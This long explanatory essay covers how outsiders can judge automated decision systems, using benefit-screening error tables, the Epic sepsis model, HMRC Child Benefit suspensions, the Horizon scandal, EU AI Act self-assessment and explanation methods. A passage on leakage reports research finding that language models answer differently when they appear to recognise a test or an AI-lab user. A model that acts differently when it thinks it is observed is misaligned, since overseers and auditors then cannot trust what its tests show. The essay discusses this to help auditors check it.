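# What evidence justifies relying on an AI system's decisions

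## What has to be shown before anyone relies on the system

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, decisions about people or things. Some of these systems add up points on a form, while others pass a whole case file to a large language model, an AI that produces text. Banks use them to grant loans, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to inspect. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes systems that produce scores or recommendations as well as final decisions, and systems that automate only an intermediate step. It gives the example of a bank whose developers run a learning algorithm over the records of past customers, some of whom repaid their loans. The algorithm produces a model that uses a new applicant's transactions to estimate the probability of repayment, and the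 bank uses that probability to decide whether to lend. There may be no person who wrote the rule that decides a given application, and the bank's own managers may be unable to read it.

Most people who have to judge such a system neither built it nor control it, and they can seldom inspect it fully. They include a court hearing an appeal against one of its decisions, a regulator considering whether its use is lawful, a ministry or hospital thinking of buying it, and a person wondering whether to object after a bank has refused them a loan. These outside parties know less about the system than the developer, who built it, or the deployer, the organisation that uses it to decide cases. What evidence would justify an outside party in letting the decisions stand?

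Asking the deployer for evidence does not always produce it. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of the UK Parliament, asked the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none of these rates. The department said it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and put the overall level of benefit fraud at 2.2%. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible, since a review need not be a fraud investigation.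 But Spencer's question about the proportion upheld also applies to reviews, and a claimant whose file the model picks has the same reason to want the answer.

### Reliance, trust and deserved trust

Relying on a system means acting on its decision without working the case out again. A caseworker who stops a payment because a red flag appears on her screen relies on the flag, whatever she thinks of it. Trust is an attitude, a person's confidence in the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, makes the same distinction and notes that trust and reliance do not always go together. Staff may have to rely on a system they distrust, and people may put great trust in one that merely tends to agree with them.

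Philosophers commonly define trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", a view that *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) adopts from earlier work. They disagree about what the extra factor is, and therefore about whether anyone can properly trust software at all. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms with them, and that an artefact disposed to meet its norms is therefore trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* replies that a tool does not plausibly have the sort of commitments or obligations that would ground trustworthiness.

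An outside party doesn't need to settle whether software can have obligations. A court deciding whether an agency may act on a system's flags needs to know how often the flags are wrong and what happens to people when they are. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, argues similarly that because users grant trust, the most anyone can offer them is justification for relying on the system. Alglave borrows a definition from the US standards institute NIST, which calls something trustworthy when there is enough evidence to support the claims made about it, so deserved trust is confidence that the evidence supports.

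Policy documents often use "trustworthiness" to mean more than reliable performance. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the European policy tradition and related standards also include transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. These all matter, but a deployer could satisfy all four and still keep making wrong decisions, so someone has to show separately that the decisions are right often enough.

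### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, an agency uses an automated system to screen 100,000 benefit claims a year. Of these, 2,000 contain an overpayment and 98,000 are sound. The system catches 1,600 of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags 4,900 of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an overpayment | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
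| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. For the agency's system, it is (1,600 + 93,100) / 100,000, or 94.7%. But a system that flagged no claims would be right about all 98,000 sound claims and wrong about the other 2,000, for an accuracy of 98%. It would beat the agency's system by more than three points without finding a single overpayment. Accuracy gives every decision the same weight, so when 98 claims in 100 are sound, it mostly measures how well a system handles sound claims.

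Reading the table one row or column at a time gives more informative figures. Sensitivity, the share of overpaid claims that the system catches, is 1,600 / 2,000, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, is 4,900 / 98,000, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are overpaid, is 1,600 / 6,500, or 24.6%. About three in four flagged claims are therefore sound, even though the system flags only one sound claim in twenty. This happens because sound claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the sound claims (4,900) is more than 80% of the overpaid ones (1,600).

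In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are bad, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 0.02, this gives 0.016 / 0.065, the same 24.6%. With *p* at 0.20, the same software reaches 80%. A developer who measures precision on a batch with a high share of bad claims will therefore report a higher figure than the deployer will get in use, where bad claims are rarer.

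Britain's Department for Work and Pensions justified using a system to score all housing benefit claims for risk by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that official figures for the next three years showed two-thirds of flagged claims were legitimate, so precision in use was about one third. A higher rate of wrong payments in the pilot group than in the ordinary caseload could explain this fall without any new fault in the software, though other causes are possible.

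### Repeatability, agreement and validity

People who call a system reliable may mean any of three things. Repeatability means the system gives the same decision when someone runs the same case again. Agreement with a reference answer means the decision matches the one the tester treats as correct, which for a benefit claim would usually be a caseworker's finding after a full review. Validity means the system measures what the decision is supposed to depend on.

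In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured repeatability and agreement on a single task. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, sorted 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, with human coders' labels as the reference answers. Yorke ran one setup five times without changes, with the model's randomness setting at zero. On average, any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and 65 questions changed topic at least once. Yorke also compared eight setups that different organisations might reasonably choose, for instance with and without worked examples in the instructions. The setups agreed with the human coders at nearly the same rate, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup.

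That last figure ought to worry anyone subject to a decision, because two versions of the benefits system could have the same error table and flag different households. Conversely, on 191 questions all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders had given another, so consistency does not establish correctness. The percentages come from an older model choosing among 21 topics, and a current model deciding whether to flag a claim may do much better or differ in other ways. But consistency and correctness remain separate properties however much models improve. A plain points score is perfectly repeatable, and if the invented agency used one, it would flag the same 4,900 sound claims on every run.

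Reference answers can be doubtful. One question in the experiment asked for support for women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders filed it under law and crime, but three of the eight setups filed it under social welfare. Yorke accepts that both readings capture part of the question, so scoring the three setups as "incorrect" means only that they disagreed with the coders.

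Validity is harder to judge from a table of results, because a system can agree with its reference answers and still measure the wrong thing for the decision. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, imagine an employer whose model accurately predicts how long staff will stay. Managers assume that applicants with low scores lack diligence, and reject them. But how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other employers offer, so the accuracy of the forecast is not evidence that these applicants lack diligence. It is also not evidence that rejecting them improves recruitment.

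They also give an example where validity is fairly well supported. Diabetes can damage the retina in ways that are visible in a photograph of the eye, and specialists grade the photographs by those signs, which explains why software that reads the images should be measuring the disease. But the evidence covers only detecting the disease in photographs, and more work is needed to show whether a particular clinic should refer or treat patients on that basis.

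In the invented agency, a flag means a higher chance of an overpayment, though an overpayment is still unlikely because precision is only 24.6%. If the agency's letters describe flagged claimants as suspected fraudsters, the agency is making a claim about intent. The table has no evidence of intent, since an overpayment can result from a late form or the agency's own mistake. Treating overpayment as fraud in this way would not change any figure in the table.

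### Turning "it is reliable" into a claim that can fail

"The system is reliable" is compatible with almost any test result. To make it testable, someone has to fill in which decisions it covers, for which population, with which errors at what rate, compared with what alternative, and at what cost to whom. Mukundan and colleagues ask institutions for much the same list, adding the setting and the period over which the claim should hold. A version for the invented agency might run as follows:

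> In the agency's yearly screening of claims already in payment, the system selects claimants for a caseworker to telephone. It flags at least 80% of the claims that a full review would find contain an overpayment, and at most 5% of those it would find sound. Caseworkers find at least ten times as many overpayments per call when they call flagged claimants as when they call claimants at random. A claimant flagged in error loses about 15 minutes and no money.

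Nearly every phrase in this statement could turn out false. The words "already in payment" exclude new claims, for which the table contains no evidence. Separate limits for the two kinds of error prevent a system from passing the test by flagging nobody. The statement specifies that a flag leads to a telephone call, so an agency that later wants to suspend payments on the same flags has to make a new statement and support it. The sample has to be large enough to support the percentages. An assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the known doubts about it, has to start from a statement about as specific as this one.

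The 5% limit applies to the average across all sound claims, so the system can meet it while treating one group badly. Suppose that 8,000 of the agency's sound claims come from people with irregular working hours and that 1,300 of the 4,900 wrong flags fall on them. Their false positive rate is then just over 16% and everyone else's is 4%, but the system still meets the limit as drafted. If the agency means the limit to hold for each group, it has to say so explicitly.

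Mukundan and colleagues argue that assessors should set the standard before testing where they can, and that no universal accuracy threshold exists. Both points follow from the error table. Someone who sees the results before setting the standard can quote 94.7%, 80% or 24.6%, all of which are true. And a threshold suited to one use of the flag will be far too strict or too lax for another, because the evidence required depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether anyone can reverse them, and what feasible alternatives the institution has.

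The system should be compared with what the agency would otherwise do, since flawless decisions are an unfair standard, and the result depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. Calling 6,500 claimants at random is a weak alternative. It would turn up about 130 overpayments, while the system finds 1,600, about twelve times as many. The alternative that matters to the agency is probably its own staff. If caseworkers choosing 6,500 claims by experience would have found 1,800 overpayments, the system does worse than they would. If they would have found 600, the system finds a thousand more overpayments and spares a thousand sound claimants a needless call. The agency may well not know which is true. Caetano and colleagues point to ample evidence that human decisions are biased and inconsistent, and warn that an organisation which has never measured its own may be "in the dark" about their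 quality. Comparing the system with caseworkers is uninformative if nobody has tested the caseworkers' decisions.

### When a flag stops the payment

Under the draft claim, a wrong flag wastes a quarter of an hour. If the agency instead stops payment on every flagged claim until the claimant proves entitlement, 4,900 households with valid claims lose income and some of them miss rent payments, even though the software and the error table haven't changed.

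If one right flag does 1 unit of good and one wrong flag does *r* units of harm, the system is better than no screening only if 1,600 is greater than 4,900*r*. This means a wrong flag must do less than about a third as much harm as a right flag does good. More generally, precision must exceed *r* / (1 + *r*). The following table shows how many wrong flags the agency could accept at different values of *r* if the number of right flags stays at 1,600. The values of *r* are also invented.

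| What a wrong flag does | *r* | Precision needed | Most wrong flags acceptable | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a phone call | 0.05 | 4.8% | 32,000 | 32.7% |
| Stops payment for some weeks | 1 | 50% | 1,600 | 1.6% |
| Stops payment and the rent goes unpaid | 3 | 75% | 533 | 0.5% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the invented system is easily accurate enough to prompt phone calls, but that rate is about three times too high for stopping payments, even on the milder estimate of the harm. A single number cannot fully capture what happens to a family without income. The public purse gains while particular households lose, which may be a reason to refuse the trade even when the total gains exceed the total losses. Legal limits on what an agency may do to a claimant also apply regardless of the totals. But an agency that stops payments without choosing a value for *r* is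 still acting as if *r* were low.

A recent British case illustrates this, though it involved a data match much simpler than most AI. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it used airline passenger data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports that HMRC stopped payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and then asked for proof of residence. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC judged 61% of the claimants concerned ineligible, against 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took the high rate to confirm that immediate suspension was right. A precision of 61% justifies suspension under the formula above only if the harm from a wrong suspension is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right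 one. HMRC seems not to have made this comparison, since its internal auditors later found no formal assessment of the risks.

For the full rollout, which began in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records that had removed people who were evidently working in the UK. The travel data also covered five years instead of the pilot's one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had found 38% of them fraudulent or incorrect and 59% eligible, including people cleared by a later payroll check. Travellers who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border were especially likely to look like emigrants. HMRC told the auditors that staff had opened the enquiries and suspended the payments, with no automated decision-making, but a wrongful suspension harms a family just as much when staff make the decision.

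The share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, on the National Audit Office's like-for-like figures. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision, after calls from claimants rose sharply, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of proof. In the pilot, HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply, so the pilot's ineligible cases may include eligible people who never answered the letter. The reference answer therefore changed between the two stages, and this change may account for some of the apparent decline in the data match's performance.

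HMRC had expected the checks to place a "small additional administrational burden" on eligible claimants, and thought this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility from time to time. An enquiry into fewer than 1% of the 6.9 million families looks light compared with a demand on all of them. But HMRC could also have written to claimants before suspending payment, a closer alternative that it adopted in March 2026, when it began giving them a month to respond. It also restored the early payroll check. It later wrote to MPs that the revised checks had moved into "controlled business-as-usual".

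The cost records were also one-sided. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, but when auditors asked how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume, it had no figure. An outside party trying to fill in the "at what cost to whom" part of a claim may find that the deployer never collected the data.

### What outsiders usually get

Outside parties rarely receive a claim as specific as the one drafted for the invented agency. They are more likely to get the developer's assurances, the system's explanations of its decisions, and reports that its users trust it. The assurances need checking because the developer has an interest in the system's adoption and may have tested it on different cases, or with different safeguards, from the deployer's. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) warn in *Beyond Explainability* that a poor explanation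 creates an illusion of understanding and can raise people's confidence in a wrong recommendation. Raees and Papangelis cite recent experiments in which measures of trust did not show whether people were relying on correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

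## What a developer's assurances are worth

A developer who reports that a system catches 80% of bad cases has usually run a test and got that result. But the result depends on how the developer chose and scored the test cases, so a buyer or a court that relies on an accurate report can still be wrong about how the system will perform in use. This happened to hospitals in the United States with software that predicts sepsis.

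### A sepsis warning at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that rereads each patient's record every 15 minutes and scores the risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

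Epic told customers that the model had an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The measure is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the score at which a hospital sets the alarm. For the same reason, nurses cannot use it to work out how many alarms they will hear or how many will be false.

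In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction tool, meaning a test on cases from a place or time that the developer did not use. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at their own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to the one US health authorities use, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the result as 0.63.

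| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, its false positive rate 17% and its precision 12%. It looks even weaker compared with ordinary care, because only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 stays with an alert to find one patient whose treatment was late.

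Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model scored this way gets credit for flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Epic replied, according to Healthcare IT News, that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But the model would also catch fewer cases at a higher threshold, and the change could not improve the 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

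University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that measured how much the timing mattered. On the same kind of comparison between patients, the model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. The 87% is a real result that a salesperson could quote, but Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the records reflected the doctors' own suspicions through the tests and treatments they ordered.

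A model's measured accuracy also depends on which hospitals it is tested at. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list results for nine hospitals from one earlier study. The area under the curve was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the one with the least sepsis, 4%. The other six fit this pattern only loosely. Still, a developer who tested at hospitals with healthier patients could unintentionally get a flattering figure.

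### What changed with the second version

The 2021 result no longer applies to hospitals that have replaced the original model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside test broadly confirmed its figure, finding 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, running silently in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

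Even an accurate figure depends on what the tester counts. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases. When they counted each encounter once, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis. When they counted every 15-minute score separately, 2% to 4% of flagged scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. The first figure is useful to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second to a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

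The headline figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advised against using scores from a patient's first hour without a blood count, because they had varied too much in its own tests. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases depending on the site. At Michigan the share was 30%, so catching 60% of the remaining cases meant catching 42% of all cases. Doctors may recognise many of the early cases unaided, and Wong and colleagues report the exclusion openly, but a buyer who saw only the 60% figure would not know about it.

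The reference answers had changed as well. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained the second version on Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues scored it by the same definition, which removed one source of disagreement between developer and hospital. But as they applied it, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counted as not having it.

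Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools and pooled the results for the five models that more than one study had tested. The figures below are areas under the curve.

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Outside tests, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
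| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The outside figure is lower every time, but the gap varies, so subtracting a fixed amount from each of Epic's claims would underrate some models and overrate others. The readmission studies included cancer patients and a hospital in Switzerland, but at three Duke University hospitals in North Carolina the readmission model scored between 0.72 and 0.76, about what Epic had claimed. The pooled figures may be too high, since researchers who get poor results are less likely to publish them.

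### Leaked test cases and models that recognise a test

Leakage happens when a system has access during training to the cases later used to test it, or when its inputs contain information that will not exist when it must decide. The blood cultures and antibiotics in the sepsis records are examples of leaked inputs.

Leaked cases can also inflate a result. Suppose the developer of the invented benefits system tests it on 1,000 overpaid claims and it catches 800, which gives the advertised sensitivity of 80%. The developer hasn't noticed that 400 of these claims come from households whose earlier, nearly identical claims were in the training records. The system catches 380 of those 400, but only 420 of the other 600, so its sensitivity for unfamiliar households is 70%. The developer could have prevented this by putting each household's claims entirely in the training data or entirely in the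 test data.

Leakage is harder to rule out with large language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the web. If someone has published a test online, the questions and answers may be in the training data. A deployer can avoid this by testing on cases that have never been public, which most agencies have in their own files.

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models adapt to whoever they believe is asking (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The researchers gave the models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models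 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says such recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

Small average effects on general tasks give an outside party a reason to ask whether the developer's test looked like ordinary work, though they don't show that a benefits screener would make different decisions under test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors must sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. As a compromise, an agency could mix test claims with known answers, including some unusual claims, into the daily caseload in the usual format. A simple points score doesn't need this precaution because it applies the same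 formula to every claim.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A hospital could test Epic's model on its own patients, but the subpostmasters who ran local British post offices had no comparable way to check Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them and their colleagues for theft and fraud because Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). Courts imprisoned some, fined others and confiscated property. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs had produced illusory gains and losses in the accounts, and that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this.

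English law once required more than the operator's word. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly, or in the words of the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that "the computer is always right", unless there is evidence to the contrary.

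According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a defendant in principle needs little to displace the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove reliability to the criminal standard. But the defendant must first find some sign of a fault, and the other side has the fault records. In December 2019, in a group action by subpostmasters, a High Court judge concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Lord Beamish, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

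It is uncertain how much of the harm the presumption itself caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* cautions that lawyers may never have quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. But a court can assume that a computer works even if no one cites a rule.

The presumption fits automated decision systems poorly for another reason. The invented agency's system wrongly flags 4,900 sound claims a year while working exactly as its developer intended. Even if a court were certain the software was operating correctly, it would have no reason to think a particular flag was right.

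Reform has been slow, and the presumption appears to remain in force in late 2026. The government asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, proposing that any change should cover evidence that software generates, including automated fraud detection, and exclude material a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment, as Parallel Parliament records. In March she proposed a milder version, which she also withdrew. It would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought no reasonable challenge possible, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, said he had left a meeting with the minister believing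 that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In September 2026 the UK government page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with a response due "in due course".

Ministers have resisted change partly because almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so a new burden of proof could delay prosecutions generally. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replies in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* that evidence used so widely can hardly stay above the law. The March amendment would have met much of the ministers' concern by admitting unchallenged evidence. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, whose criminal courts still function.

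Federal judges in the United States have been considering a draft Rule 707 for AI output that a party presents without an expert witness (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The party would have to establish that the output came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how. In May 2026 the advisory committee did not recommend adopting the rule, and it plans further study. Some commenters had argued that there was no problem yet to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

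### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Regulators can also accept a developer's word before a system goes into use. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, among them hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. For most of these, Article 43(2) has the provider, usually the developer, assess its own system without an outside body. The provider checks its quality management, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which need an outside assessment. EU legislators said they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers' experience was in product safety, where the risks are different.

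Even this self-assessment is not yet compulsory. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that it delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. A buyer who hears in December 2026 that a benefits-screening system "complies with the AI Act" should ask which duties the developer means.

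Once it applies, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in its instructions for use. Outside parties will then have a stated figure to check. But the Act does not prescribe one measure for every system, so a provider could still choose a flattering one.

### When a developer's documents are useful

Developers know their systems better than anyone else. Epic found in its own testing that first-hour scores without a blood count were erratic, which an outside team might have taken a long time to discover. A developer also knows which data went into training, what changed between versions and which designs failed. An assessor who ignored the developer's documents would miss this information.

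A developer's documents are most useful when they contain claims that someone else can test. Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version was specific enough for four health systems to compare with their own results. It was much less useful to a patient or a court, because Epic gave it to the researchers in an online meeting. Epic's written descriptions of its models are on a website that requires a customer institution's login.

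A checkable claim deserves more weight if the developer faces a penalty when it is false. Under Article 99(5) of the AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The provision does not cover what a salesperson tells a buyer, but buyers can write a penalty into the contract, such as a refund if the system's sensitivity on their own cases falls below the promised level.

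Penalties for false claims would not have helped with Epic's first sepsis model, because the advertised figure was true of the test Epic had run. A penalty would have worked only if Epic had promised a result for patients whom doctors did not yet suspect of having sepsis. The more precisely a developer states the cases, timing and scoring behind a claim, the more likely a misleading claim is to also be false.

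### Questions to ask of a developer's figure

1. Which cases did the developer use, from which places and years, and how do they differ from the deployer's?
2. Could any test case, or a close copy, have been in the training data?
3. Would every input have been available at the moment when the decision has to be made?
4. How many cases did the developer leave out, and what would the figure be if they all counted as errors?
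5. Where did the reference answers come from, and which bad cases would they miss?
6. What are the sensitivity, false positive rate and precision at the threshold the deployer will use, and what share of the test cases were bad?
7. Which other measures did the developer calculate, and what were the results?
8. If the system contains a language model, could it have distinguished the test from ordinary work?
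9. Who without a stake in the system has repeated the test, and did they use the version now on sale?
10. What does the developer lose if the figure turns out to be wrong?
11. Will the developer let the buyer run the system silently on its own cases, as Patel and colleagues recommend, before anyone acts on its output?

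## Whether an outsider can check the explanations that come with decisions

A developer's figures describe a system's decisions as a whole, but a claimant wants to know about their own. Suppose the invented agency's system takes 20 facts from each claim, gives the claim a risk score out of 100 and flags it if the score is 60 or above. A woman with two part-time jobs who reported a change of hours late scores exactly 60, so the system flags her claim. The agency writes to tell her that her irregular hours were the main reason. Could she, a group of claimants or a court find out whether that is true?

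Several methods produce such explanations for systems that score or sort cases. Language models can also write out reasons for their own answers, but whether those are the real reasons is a separate question.

### Weights, local rules and "what if"

Many explanations give each fact a weight. A popular method called LIME makes several hundred altered copies of the claim, runs the system on all of them and fits a weighted sum to the results (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, *ExpProof*, 2025). Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The facts with the largest weights become the explanation.

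SHAP, another common method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. Suppose the average claim scores 10. Claims with the woman's irregular hours average 30 if everything else varies, claims with her late report average 20, and claims with both, like hers, score 60. Her hours therefore add 20 points if SHAP counts them first (from 10 to 30) and 40 if it counts them after the late report (from 20 to 60). SHAP credits her hours with the mean, 30 points, and by the same calculation credits the late report with 20. The credits add up to 50, the difference between her score and the average. With 20 facts, SHAP averages over every order in which it could add them.

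An explanation can also be a rule that holds for similar cases, such as "the system flags claims with irregular hours and two or more employers". Whoever produces the rule can report how many cases it covers and how often it holds. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives an example in which a model trained on US census records predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than $50,000 a year. A tool called Anchors produced a rule that covered 1,690 people and matched the model's prediction for 1,655 of them, or 98%. The conditions were a high-school education or less, no capital gains, and a low value of a statistical weight that the census attaches to each record. The rule describes the model well, but few people would accept the last condition as a reason for anyone's income.

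A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result: "If your hours had been regular, the system would not have flagged your claim." Since the woman scored exactly 60, reporting the change on time would also have prevented the flag. Both statements are true, and the agency can choose which to send her.

### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because a reader who understood the system well enough to do so would not need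 them.

Trials with users don't show whether an explanation reflects how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

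A more direct test is whether the explanation reproduces the system's decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that even close agreement can mislead. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS does not seem to follow a simple formula, so ProPublica's formula could have given weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin does not claim that COMPAS ignores race, only that the formula could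 not settle the question.

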